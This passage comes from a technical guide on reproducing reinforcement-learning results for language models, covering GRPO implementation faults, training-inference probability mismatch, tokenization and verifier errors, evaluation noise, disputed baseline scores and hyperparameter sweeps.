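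The two sets of results are compatible if the responses in the second were fresh or nearly fresh, because clipping has almost no effect when every ratio is close to 1. Carrino and colleagues did find that one change mattered, which was setting all negative advantages to zero so that the model learned only from its better responses. This lowered the smallest model's average from 25.6% to 17.0%, below its 19.8% before training. The two larger models lost 1.6 and 0.3 points.

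These results come from small models on mostly easy problems and may not hold at larger scales. In the 30B model that Dong and colleagues trained, for example, tighter token clipping coincided with faster growth in the mismatch between the sampling and training software, a known sign of instability.

In Hou's experiments, at least, decisions outside the loss mattered more. Tripling the learning rate lowered final accuracy from 52.6% to 37.2%. When a prompt with three worked examples was replaced by one with only the question and an instruction to box the answer, the same loss reached 8.9% with one seed and 1.3% with the other. The untrained model almost never answered correctly with that shorter prompt, so nearly every group had eight rewards of zero and no gradient. Replacing the verifier with one that checked only the answer's format left 30% and 16% of the usual gain on the test questions,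 while randomly reversing 10% of the correct verifier's verdicts did not measurably reduce accuracy.

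## Errors outside the formula and how to detect them

A program can compute the loss correctly and still train the model on the wrong tokens, probabilities or rewards. These faults often produce no error message. Training continues and the score is lower than expected, just as it would be if the method didn't work.

In most large systems, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang samples the rollouts, and a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradient and sends new weights back. In between, other code formats the conversation, runs any tools the model calls and scores the result.

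### Two engines, two probabilities

The policy gradient assumes that the rollouts come from the model whose weights it updates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this assumption can fail even when the engines used for generation and training have identical weights. For certain tokens, vLLM, which generated the rollouts, gave a probability of 1, while FSDP, which was used for training, gave a probability of 0. They released code for a correction, which verl, OpenRLHF and several other libraries adopted within three weeks.

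The differences arise because the two engines use different GPU code and add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Even a single engine can change the order when the batch size changes. BF16, the usual number format, keeps only about eight significant binary digits, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks, are especially vulnerable because a tiny difference can send a token to different subnetworks.

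The token probabilities from the training and inference engines differ little on average, but they differ a lot for a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The inference engine generated "The problem states that", while the training engine, with the same weights, ranked a colon and a line break as the most likely continuation after "states".

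The standard correction multiplies each token's term in the loss by

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{train}(\text{token }t)}{\pi_{infer}(\text{token }t)}$$

with both probabilities computed from the weights that produced the rollout. This is separate from the ratio in the GRPO objective, which corrects for updates made since then. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the training engine gives it 0.5. The token turns up only 80% as often as it should, and a weight of 1.25 compensates.

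The exact ratio can be very large. If the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1, the weight is 100 and one token can dominate the update. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratios in a mixture-of-experts model and found that a bound on the random error in the gradient was more than twenty times higher with the exact correction than with none.

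Yao and colleagues therefore capped the weight, a method called truncated importance sampling. With a cap of 2, the token above gets a weight of 2 instead of 100, which adds some bias but removes most of the noise. Other methods discard tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval, or discard whole responses. Yu and colleagues make the cap tighter for tokens that the model is confident about. Their method had the highest average score of those they compared on three mixture-of-experts models. If a paper mentions only "importance-sampling correction", readers can't tell which of these methods it used or what cap or interval it set.

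To measure the damage, the zero-mismatch study used VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a simple policy-gradient method, the run that sampled with vLLM began to decline after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The same run with VeXact reached 0.534. In GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the training reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, in the common setup where the training engine recomputes the old probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps and later to almost zero. Truncating the weights and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch nearly restored the VeXact curve.

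Raising the precision of one engine alone can make training worse. In Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026), engineers tested new code by rewarding Qwen3-0.6B for short answers, which any working algorithm should learn within a few steps. With the trainer in FP32 and vLLM in the less precise BF16, the model did not learn. The precision gap pushed some tokens' ratios past the clipping limit, so those tokens lost their gradient even though the model's behaviour on them had not changed. When the engineers removed the gap from the ratio and left the gradient in FP32, the model learned.

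Researchers disagree about how best to fix the training-inference mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traces it to BF16 and recommends FP16, which has smaller rounding errors. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) treats it as an optimisation problem and changes the learning-rate schedule. A small test by Hugging Face partly supports both views. Training succeeded with FP16 or FP32 in both engines, but it also succeeded with mismatched precision at a learning rate ten times higher. One run with BF16 in both engines failed, probably because the trainer also stored its weights in BF16, where updates of about 10⁻⁶ are mostly lost to rounding.

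Outdated weights also cause mismatch, since many systems keep sampling with old weights while the trainer updates them. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two causes on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and released their code. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps, once with a sampler in the coarse FP8 format and once with a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout. Score centering, one of the corrections they tested, subtracts the average gradient implied by the sampler's probabilities at each position.

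| Correction | Accuracy, FP8 sampler | Accuracy, outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either mismatch reached 46.5%. Score centering matched that result when the sampler used FP8, but when the sampler was outdated, it did worse than importance sampling. A team that reproduces a method on an asynchronous system may therefore need a different correction from the one in the paper, even if it copies every published setting. However, the outdated sampler is an extreme case, because real systems usually refresh the weights more often than every 40 steps.

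### Tokens the model never sampled

A chat template turns a list of messages into one string, with markers that show whose turn it is, and a tokenizer then splits the string into tokens. Turning tokens into text and back doesn't always recover the same tokens. A model might generate "hello" as two tokens, "he" and "llo", while the tokenizer would encode the whole word as one.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a tokenization error that can occur when training a model that uses tools. A simple implementation decodes each response into text, looks for a tool call, adds the tool's result to the conversation and tokenizes everything again for training. Some tokens may differ even though the text is the same, in which case the update changes the probability of tokens that the model never chose. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists this error among the causes of mismatched probabilities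 in multi-turn conversations.

Templates can also add tokens. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a fault reported as issue 2165 in verl's public repository and reproduced by six users. During GRPO training of Qwen3-4B, the training side added to the model's turns an empty thinking block that had not been there during inference. This shifted the loss mask, which marks the tokens the model wrote, by tens of tokens in conversations of about 40,000 tokens. With a shifted mask, training can include a tool's output and skip part of the model's own answer.

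*Agentic RL* solves this by storing the sampled token IDs and never re-encoding the decoded text. The program still decodes the IDs, but only to find tool calls. Adding a tool result must also not change how the template renders earlier messages. A short test renders a dummy conversation with and without the result and checks that the longer version begins with the shorter one. Of 19 model families, only the original Qwen3 failed, because its template puts an empty thinking block in the last assistant turn and removes it when a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

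Storing the IDs is not enough for agents that rewrite their own history, such as coding agents that replace old turns with a summary. The model sampled its later answers with the edited conversation as context, not the original. *Agentic RL* recommends treating everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and training only on what follows, which may be a small part of a long rollout.

A missing stop string can add unwanted tokens to the training data. In Search-R1, the model writes a search query between two tags, receives documents and eventually gives its answer between another pair of tags. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* reports that, during a reproduction of Search-R1, SGLang did not stop at the closing tags. The model kept writing, and the program added the extra tokens to the rollout and trained on them. The stored probabilities were also no longer aligned with the tokens.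 Listing the two closing tags as stop strings fixed the problem, but a paper could easily omit this setting.

### Rewards that are really errors

Verifiers crash, time out and lose their connection to the sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run a model's code. The library must then either assign the rollout a reward or exclude it. Suppose two of four responses are correct and the verifier crashes on one of the correct ones. The table shows the resulting advantages, without division by the standard deviation.

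| Treatment of the crash | Correct, scored | Correct, crashed | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward of zero | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Response left out | +0.67 | none | −0.33 |

With a reward of zero, training discourages a correct answer. It also changes the advantages of the other three responses.

Masters and colleagues found that Verifiers, a library from Prime Intellect, turns an exception in a reward function into a zero and includes it in the group average. In TRL, a reward function that returns nothing produces a missing value, which the version they audited skips when it adds up the scores from all the reward functions. A response scored by several functions therefore keeps its other scores, but if there is only one function, the sum is zero, the same reward Verifiers gives after an exception.

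In open-r1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a sandbox exception gives every program in the batch a reward of zero and prints a message. Every group then has equal rewards and no gradient, which looks the same as a batch of problems that are too hard. A team reproducing a method with slower sandboxes could have this problem even if the original team did not. None of the 50 training and evaluation repositories in the audit reported the number of failed rollouts next to the main score, so a reader usually can't tell how often this happened.

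### Six attempts to reproduce agent training

The log that describes the Search-R1 fault is one practitioner's record of six recipes for training agents with reinforcement learning. Because public code existed, the practitioner mostly tried to run and adapt it rather than re-implement the recipes from a paper.

| Recipe | Outcome | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals (command-line tasks) | Success rate rose from 15.5% to about 51% | 138 of 2,492 task environments failed to build |
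| Echo (a follow-up with an extra loss) | GRPO rose from 25.4% to 30.8%; Echo crashed at step 23 | Inference software; 6,170 of 8,770 tasks unpublished |
| slime's coding agent | Never trained | No sandbox service or training data |
| Polar (fixing bugs in code repositories) | Reward oscillated; abandoned | Stuck agents, memory errors and invalid gradients |
| tau-bench (customer service) | Score rose from 73.9% to 79.1%; paused | About 20 minutes per step, mostly waiting for an outside model |
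| Search-R1 (answering questions by search) | Reward rose steadily | Missing stop strings, since fixed |

The Endless Terminals and Search-R1 reproductions worked. Models also learned with GRPO in the Echo and tau-bench attempts, but software problems kept training with Echo's new loss from finishing, and slow responses from an outside service made tau-bench impractical. Even without the software problems, missing data would have prevented a full reproduction of Echo. The slime recipe lacked both data and a sandbox.

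According to the log, the reinforcement-learning idea reproduces and the infrastructure is the hard part. That is a reasonable conclusion for tau-bench and slime, but the Polar result is ambiguous. The Polar attempt used a 4B model instead of the original 32B, 293 tasks instead of 4,500, and a learning rate ten times lower. Any of these differences could have contributed to the unstable reward.

The successful reproductions are also partial. The Endless Terminals attempt used fewer training tasks than the paper and was tested on new tasks from the same generator, not on the harder Terminal-Bench. For Search-R1, the log shows a rising curve but no final accuracy to compare with the published one. The only evidence that Echo beats GRPO is a lead of 27.9% to 24.2% at one checkpoint, on 60 tasks with four attempts each, which could easily be chance.

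### A sequence of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that take minutes and move on to full training runs only when those pass.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the loss and gradient with a hand calculation on a tiny batch | Errors in sign, averaging, clipping or stop-gradients | Wrong tokens, probabilities or rewards |
| Read rollouts with the loss mask and rewards marked | Missing stop strings, shifted masks, wrong verdicts | Different tokens that spell the same text |
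| Compare sampled token IDs with those in the training batch | Re-tokenization and template insertions | Numerical differences |
| Compare each token's probability in the two engines | Rounding, outdated weights, different sampling settings | Wrong rewards |
| Confirm that the ratios are 1 on the first update | Inconsistent calculations of old and current probabilities | Engine mismatch, if the trainer supplies both |
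| Train on a trivial reward, such as short answers | A broken link between reward and weights | Faults in the real verifier or tools |
| Recover a known result with the baseline method | The combined effect of many faults | Small faults and late collapses |

The hand calculation needs ratios other than 1, because with ratios of 1 the GRPO loss can be zero whether or not the program is correct (see the previous section). Suppose a correct response has an advantage of +1 and token ratios of 1.1 and 1.3, and a wrong one has an advantage of −1 and ratios of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. With a clip range of 0.2 and no KL penalty, the terms in the objective are 1.1 and 1.2 for the correct response and −0.8, −1.0 and −1.5 for the wrong one. These average 1.15 and −1.1. The objective is the mean of the two averages, 0.025, so the loss is −0.025.

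A program that averages over all five tokens gives a loss of +0.2. One that clips every ratio but leaves out the minimum gives −0.075. A missing stop-gradient doesn't change the loss, so the test should compare gradients too.

The comparison between engines should include the largest difference as well as the mean, because a few extreme tokens can cause much of the damage. It should also use the probabilities the engine sampled from. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest, and Yao and colleagues had to patch vLLM to return the adjusted values.

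Checking that the ratios are 1 on the first update does not detect a mismatch between the training and inference engines if the training engine recomputes the old probabilities. The training engine is then dividing its own probabilities by themselves, so the ratios are 1 however much the inference engine's probabilities differ. In the zero-mismatch study, KL estimates based on these ratios stayed nearly flat during the first 700 steps of the failing GRPO run, while its reward fell by half. The check does measure the mismatch if the old probabilities come from the inference engine.

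Clipping rates are worth recording for the same reason. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report from the company Fireworks of a GLM-5.2 run in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and reward collapsed around step 20. A run with identical probabilities in both engines clipped no tokens and remained stable.

Reproducing a known result is the broadest check, but the run has to be long enough. The vLLM run with Qwen3-30B-A3B improved for 280 steps before it declined, so a team that stopped at step 200 would have concluded that its system worked.

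### Interpreting a null result

When a new method produces no gain, the team needs evidence that its system could have detected one. The team can get that evidence from a positive control, in which it runs the same code in a setting where a gain should appear.

Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, trained a 4B model on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as clicking buttons and filling in forms. Before reinforcement learning, supervised training had brought the model to 27 successes in 55 episodes, or 49.1%. They ran 18 configurations that differed in learning rate, KL weight, starting model, clip range and seed. The best solved 29 episodes. Higher learning rates lowered success to 33.3% and then to zero.

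They then kept the code, reward and training recipe but changed the tasks. They chose ten of the 119 MiniWoB tasks on which the model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions at random than when it always took the most likely token (greedy decoding). In a line-drawing task, for example, greedy decoding never succeeded, while sampling succeeded more than half the time. On these ten tasks, the best configuration raised success from 20% to 42% (the 95% interval for the gain was 8 to 40 points). Five of the six configurations gained at least 12 points.

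This is good evidence that the pipeline could learn, so a general bug probably didn't cause the first result, although a fault that affected only some tasks is still possible. Gan and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with 25 seeds, and four of the five strongest configurations were within five points of the starting model, which makes a large missed gain unlikely. However, they report that the updates in nine of the 18 runs were too small to change the model's behaviour, so those runs hardly tested GRPO.

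Gan and colleagues conclude that GRPO can improve an agent only when sampling already beats greedy decoding, but they have limited evidence for such a strict rule. On the original tasks, sampling succeeded 32% to 38% of the time and greedy decoding 49%. GRPO trains the sampled behaviour, but the evaluation used greedy decoding, so an improvement in sampling from 35% to 45% could have gone unnoticed. The ten new tasks also started from a much lower score. Comparing the two success rates before training is useful and takes little compute, but a reproduction should measure both again afterwards.

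### Repeating a comparison in other software

Running the same comparison in a second library tests whether the result depends on the library. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a target for every token of the student's own rollouts. At matched settings and equal training compute, GRPO reached higher accuracy than distillation from an outside teacher. The ranking was the same in verl and in Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines Lab.

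A bug in one library is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ranking. But the same team ran both versions, so a mistake in its data, prompts or understanding of distillation could have affected both. The ranking also depends on the experimental setup. Distillation won on mathematics when the team sampled one rollout per prompt instead of eight, and it was far more efficient when the teacher was a copy of the student already trained with GRPO. A second team using either setup could get the opposite result even with correct code.

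### Coding agents as re-implementers

Coding agents can also write the new implementation. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released with its code in April 2025, tests this on 20 machine-learning papers from ICML 2024. The agent receives a paper and has to write a repository from scratch, including a script that runs the experiments. It may not use the original authors' code, even if it is public.

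The papers' authors helped write the grading rubrics, which contain 8,316 requirements. These cover whether the code implements parts of the method, whether it runs, and whether the results match the paper's. A language model grades the attempts. In the original tests, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, machine-learning PhD students reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Those models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026.

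An agent can earn much of its PaperBench score for code that implements the described method, even if the results don't match. Graders could miss the faults in this section, because a missing stop string or a shifted mask doesn't necessarily contradict anything in the paper. So an agent's re-implementation needs the same checks as a person's.

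## How far the published score can be trusted as a target

A correct re-implementation can still miss the published score. The original run may have been lucky, or the original team may have scored the base model too low, which makes the gain look bigger than it is. Before treating a shortfall as a failure, a team needs to know how much scores vary by chance and whether the published scores for the base and trained models are both reliable.

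### Decoding, problems and training seeds

Suppose a model can solve 30% of competition problems, and a benchmark has 30 of them, as AIME 2024 does. With one response per problem, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{30}}=0.084$$

or about 8 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 14% to 46%.

This error has two parts. Decoding is random, so the model solves some problems on one attempt and not on the next. The choice of problems also matters, because another 30 might be easier or harder. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, n is the number of problems and k is the number of responses to each, then

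$$SE^2=\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\text{mean}[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

Only the second term, the decoding part, shrinks as k grows. For example, suppose the model solves 5 of the 30 problems 90% of the time, 9 of them half the time and the other 16 never, so its average is 30%. With one response per problem, decoding contributes 5.5 points of error and the choice of problems contributes 6.3, which combine to 8.4. With 32 responses per problem (avg@32), the decoding part falls to 1.0 point, but the total is still 6.4.

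A team that only wants to recover a score on AIME 2024 can ignore the first term, because it will use the same 30 problems. Anyone claiming that a method improves performance on competition mathematics in general has to allow for both terms. Comparing two models on the same problems helps, since a hard set lowers both scores.

Training adds a third source of randomness, because two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. avg@k doesn't measure this variation because it samples many responses from one model. The size of the effect varies a lot between studies. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting, and found a standard deviation between runs of less than 0.5 points for a 32B model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7B model. If the standard deviation is 1 point, a team needs five or six runs per method for an 80% chance of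 detecting a 2-point gain.

The spread across seeds can also differ between the two models being compared. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same GRPO training to two versions of a vision-language model, with three seeds each. One averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, and the other averaged 67.47% with a standard deviation of 1.08 points. The better version scored higher with all three seeds, which is good evidence for the ranking, but three runs are too few to establish that it is also more stable.

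In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35B model three times with the same configuration and found that accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change they had made to the data or recipe. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that confirming a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs per configuration, and a 3.2-point effect about 40. The language and length of the model's reasoning hardly changed between seeds, so a single run can be enough to measure stable properties like these. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of post-training, accepts one seed for speed measurements but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

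Few papers measure seed noise in both training and evaluation. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, repeated training three times and, separately, repeated the evaluation with three seeds. Their method still showed a gain in both checks. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, trained a search agent with five seeds per method and reported average scores of 0.428 ± 0.008 for their method and 0.404 ± 0.008 for a baseline, a gap three times the spread. Their main table is weaker evidence because it takes baseline scores from the original papers where the evaluation protocols match. One of those baselines trails by only 1.4 points, which a lucky seed or a small difference in evaluation could explain.

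### Re-measuring published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed study of evaluation noise in this area, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and released their code, prompts and model outputs. The papers they examined sampled between 1 and 64 responses per problem, with length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

They first tested nine models with 1.5B or 7B parameters, varying one part of the evaluation at a time. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and top-p restricts it to the most likely tokens.

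| What changed | Largest reported difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seed (20 runs) | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster (five tested) | 8 points |
| Evaluation software (two packages) | 4.5 points |

Short length limits also lowered scores by cutting off answers, and instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template.

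Some of these figures are uncertain. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the seed effect as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but decoding noise on 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds. Part of the cluster effect is probably chance, because five averages of ten runs each would typically span about 4 points even on identical machines. The software comparison used three seeds and two models, one of which scored the same in both packages.

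They then re-evaluated published models on six mathematics benchmarks, with ten seeds on the three smallest. Tu, Wu and colleagues re-evaluated many of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), using avg@32, a shared verifier and a shared family of prompts. The table gives AIME 2024 scores, with the gain over the re-measured base model in brackets.

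| Model | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5B) | 46.7% | 29.7% (+1.0) | 30.9% (−0.2) |
| STILL-3 (1.5B) | 39.3% | 34.7% (+6.0) | 31.5% (+0.3) |
| DeepScaleR (1.5B) | 43.1% | 37.0% (+8.3) | 38.5% (+7.4) |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 43.3% | 28.0% (+7.3) | 26.7% (+11.0) |

The base model for the first three is R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on responses from R1. Open-RS3's gain over the base model disappears in both studies. DeepScaleR still improves on the base model, although its score is 5 or 6 points lower than published.

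Oat-Zero-7B is the Dr. GRPO model behind the 43.3% headline result discussed earlier. Liu and colleagues got that score from one greedy response per problem. A team that aimed for 43.3% would probably miss it even with a perfect copy of the model, but the model does beat its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by a clear margin.

It is harder to tell whether STILL-3's gain is real. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement, but one of their figures compares the new models' gains with the spread of individual base-model runs, and an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. By their numbers, the 6.0-point gain has a decoding standard error of about 2.3, so it is unlikely to be decoding noise alone. But the gain was only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, and Tu and colleagues found almost none on AIME 2024, so any real gain is probably small.

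Hochlehnert and colleagues single out two exceptions. DeepScaleR gained 0.5 points on Minerva and 2.9 to 8.3 on the other five benchmarks. Open Reasoner-Zero-7B beat the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by 6.7 to 8.9 points on those five. They write that it led on every benchmark, but in their table it is 3.3 points behind on Minerva.

The study's pessimistic conclusions apply mainly to models that had already learned from R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning worked more reliably on models that had only been pretrained. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. These gains were real but no better than those from ordinary post-training, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9%.

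Tu and colleagues also found several scores close to the published ones. DAPO's 32B model scored 51.6% on AIME 2024, compared with a published 50.0%, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B scored 77.3%, compared with 78.6%. Polaris-7B scored lower than published on AIME 2024 (66.5%, compared with 72.6%) but higher on AMC 2023 (93.6%, compared with 89.0%). Tu and colleagues caution that some of these differences come from comparing different metrics or decoding settings. Their results confirm the 2025 finding about Open-RS but do not support a general rule that published scores are too high.

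### Base models scored too low

If a paper understates its base model's score, a new method can seem to work when it has only taught the model to put its answers in the right format. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the base-model scores in seven widely shared papers with Qwen's official figures or with those in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu also co-wrote. Most of the papers' scores were much lower. In several cases, even the trained model scored lower than Qwen or *A Sober Look* had reported for its base model.

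The best-documented case is *Spurious Rewards*, which claimed that random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost as much as correct ones. The paper reported MATH-500 gains of 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct ones. Graphcore Research's summary of the paper gives the disputed scores for the base model as 49.4% and 64.3%. If the base model's score is 64.3% and the scores after training are right, the gains shrink to 6.5 and 13.9 points.

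Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondhand summary of the critique, lists the other six papers:

| Paper | Alleged fault in scoring the base model |
|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | Unsuitable temperature; different evaluation before and after training |
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | Answer format that the model did not follow |
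| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | No worked examples in the prompt; poor answer format |
| *VeriFree* | Temperature of 0, against Qwen's advice |
| *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Temperature too low |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Score below other measurements; cause uncertain |

The summary of the one-example paper reports a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 51.7%. With that baseline, the gain would fall from 37.6 points to 21.9, which is still large.

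All of these corrections have the same weakness. Chandak and colleagues did not run the models, so they compared a trained model's score under one setup with a base model's score under another. A better prompt or answer parser might have raised both scores equally, leaving the gain unchanged. The critique shows that the published gains are uncertain, but only a new evaluation of both models could show how much of each gain is real.

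*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the *Spurious Rewards* team, bears on the dispute, although the team did not present it as a reply. It reports that the team's results hold across several prompts, and it links to their code and models. It also reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards had added. This supports Chandak and colleagues' main point that a gain of this size need not involve any new reasoning ability.

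The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (2026) still reports a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. It now attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen behaviors the model learned in pretraining. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such results to how well a model already suits the task.

### One set of outputs, several scores

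Two teams can report different scores from identical responses if their code handles failed runs differently. Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found none that reported failed runs beside the main score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository contains two evaluations that behave differently. In 11 entries, serious failures silently changed the score. Another 31 entries dropped failures without a visible count, and nine recorded them somewhere less prominent. These counts don't estimate how common each practice is, because Masters and colleagues picked the repositories by category instead of at random.

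They also documented 37 discrepancies. Each is a pair of conventions that give different values for success, cost or time, so 37 is not a count of faulty repositories. For example, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with one team's code and 48.8% with another's. The two programs used different prompts and extracted answers differently, so the model's outputs may have differed too.

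A cleaner test is to keep the outputs fixed and change only the scoring rule, which Masters and colleagues did for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Scoring rules compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Variants of the scoring code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Variants of answer extraction | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 points |
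| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database state or the tool calls made | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Above-median result or gold medal | 20.9 points |

The MLE-Bench difference is the largest, but beating the median and winning gold are obviously different achievements, so it would mislead readers only if a paper called both a "pass" without defining the term. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules are reasonable ways to judge whether an agent completed its task, and switching between them reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

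How missing answers are handled can also change a comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, the agent SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 tasks, while Agentless submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are left out.

Post-training can change how often a model answers. On a factual question set, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. A scoring rule that counts unanswered questions as wrong could therefore show a gain for the reasoning model, even though it was no more accurate on the questions both attempted.

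To make such differences traceable, Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each result. It contains the complete record of every run: the task, the model's messages and tool calls, the environment's responses, any files produced, timings and failures. It also lists the version of each scoring rule and what that rule ignored or excluded. If privacy or licensing prevents full release, the card lists what is missing. Masters and colleagues released software that produces these cards, along with 21 examples.

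With a card, a team attempting a reproduction could run its own scoring code on the original outputs. If the result differs from the published score, the two teams' scoring rules differ, and retraining the model won't close that gap. The card can't show how much the score would have varied with another training run, and it doesn't stop researchers from publishing only their best result.

### Setting a target

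The team should start by fixing one evaluation setup, including the problems, prompt, temperature, length limit, scoring code and hardware, and should save every output. Before choosing the prompt, it should try a few reasonable ones on the base model, because a prompt that the model can't follow will inflate any later gain. It should then measure the base model and, if the original team released one, the trained checkpoint. Ten responses per problem is a sensible minimum for a small benchmark.

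The target is the difference in solve rate between the checkpoint and the base model, calculated problem by problem. If the checkpoint solves a problem in 60% of attempts and the base model in 40%, the difference is 20 points. The gain is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of problems. This standard error accounts for both decoding noise and the choice of problems.

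For example, suppose the gain is 6 points and the per-problem differences have a standard deviation of 30 points. On 500 problems, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval is 3.4 to 8.6. On AIME's 30 problems, the interval is about −5 to 17, so AIME alone would be of little use as a target.

The interval also has to allow for training noise, because a released checkpoint usually comes from one run, possibly the best of several. The team can estimate this noise by repeating its own training. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the interval on 500 problems widens to 2.7–9.3.

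When there is no checkpoint, the team can still re-measure the base model. If the new score matches the published one, the published gain is a reasonable target, though the team has to estimate its uncertainty. If the new score is much higher, the target becomes a rough range. For *Spurious Rewards* with random rewards, the range would be from 6.5 points (the published final score minus the higher base score) to 21.4 points (the published gain).

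## Designing a hyperparameter sweep that treats method and baseline alike

Once a team has a working program and a realistic target, it still has to find the settings that the paper left out. It usually runs a sweep, which is a set of training runs that differ in hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The sweep's design can decide the outcome of a comparison, because a method tends to look better when the team tries more configurations of it.

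### What to vary, and in what order

A useful first step is to list every setting the program needs, with the paper's value where it gives one. Stated values stay fixed at first, since changing them tests a slightly different method. Each missing value needs a default, which can come from the authors' code, their other papers or the library. The sweep then covers only the few defaults that are likely to affect the results.

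The sweep should start with the learning rate. Tripling it lowered the score of Hou's model by 15 points, far more than any change of loss did, and higher rates reduced the successes of Gan and colleagues' web agent to zero. The grid should be logarithmic, for example 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, because the ratio between two rates matters more than the difference. Five evenly spaced values over the same range would leave nothing between 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

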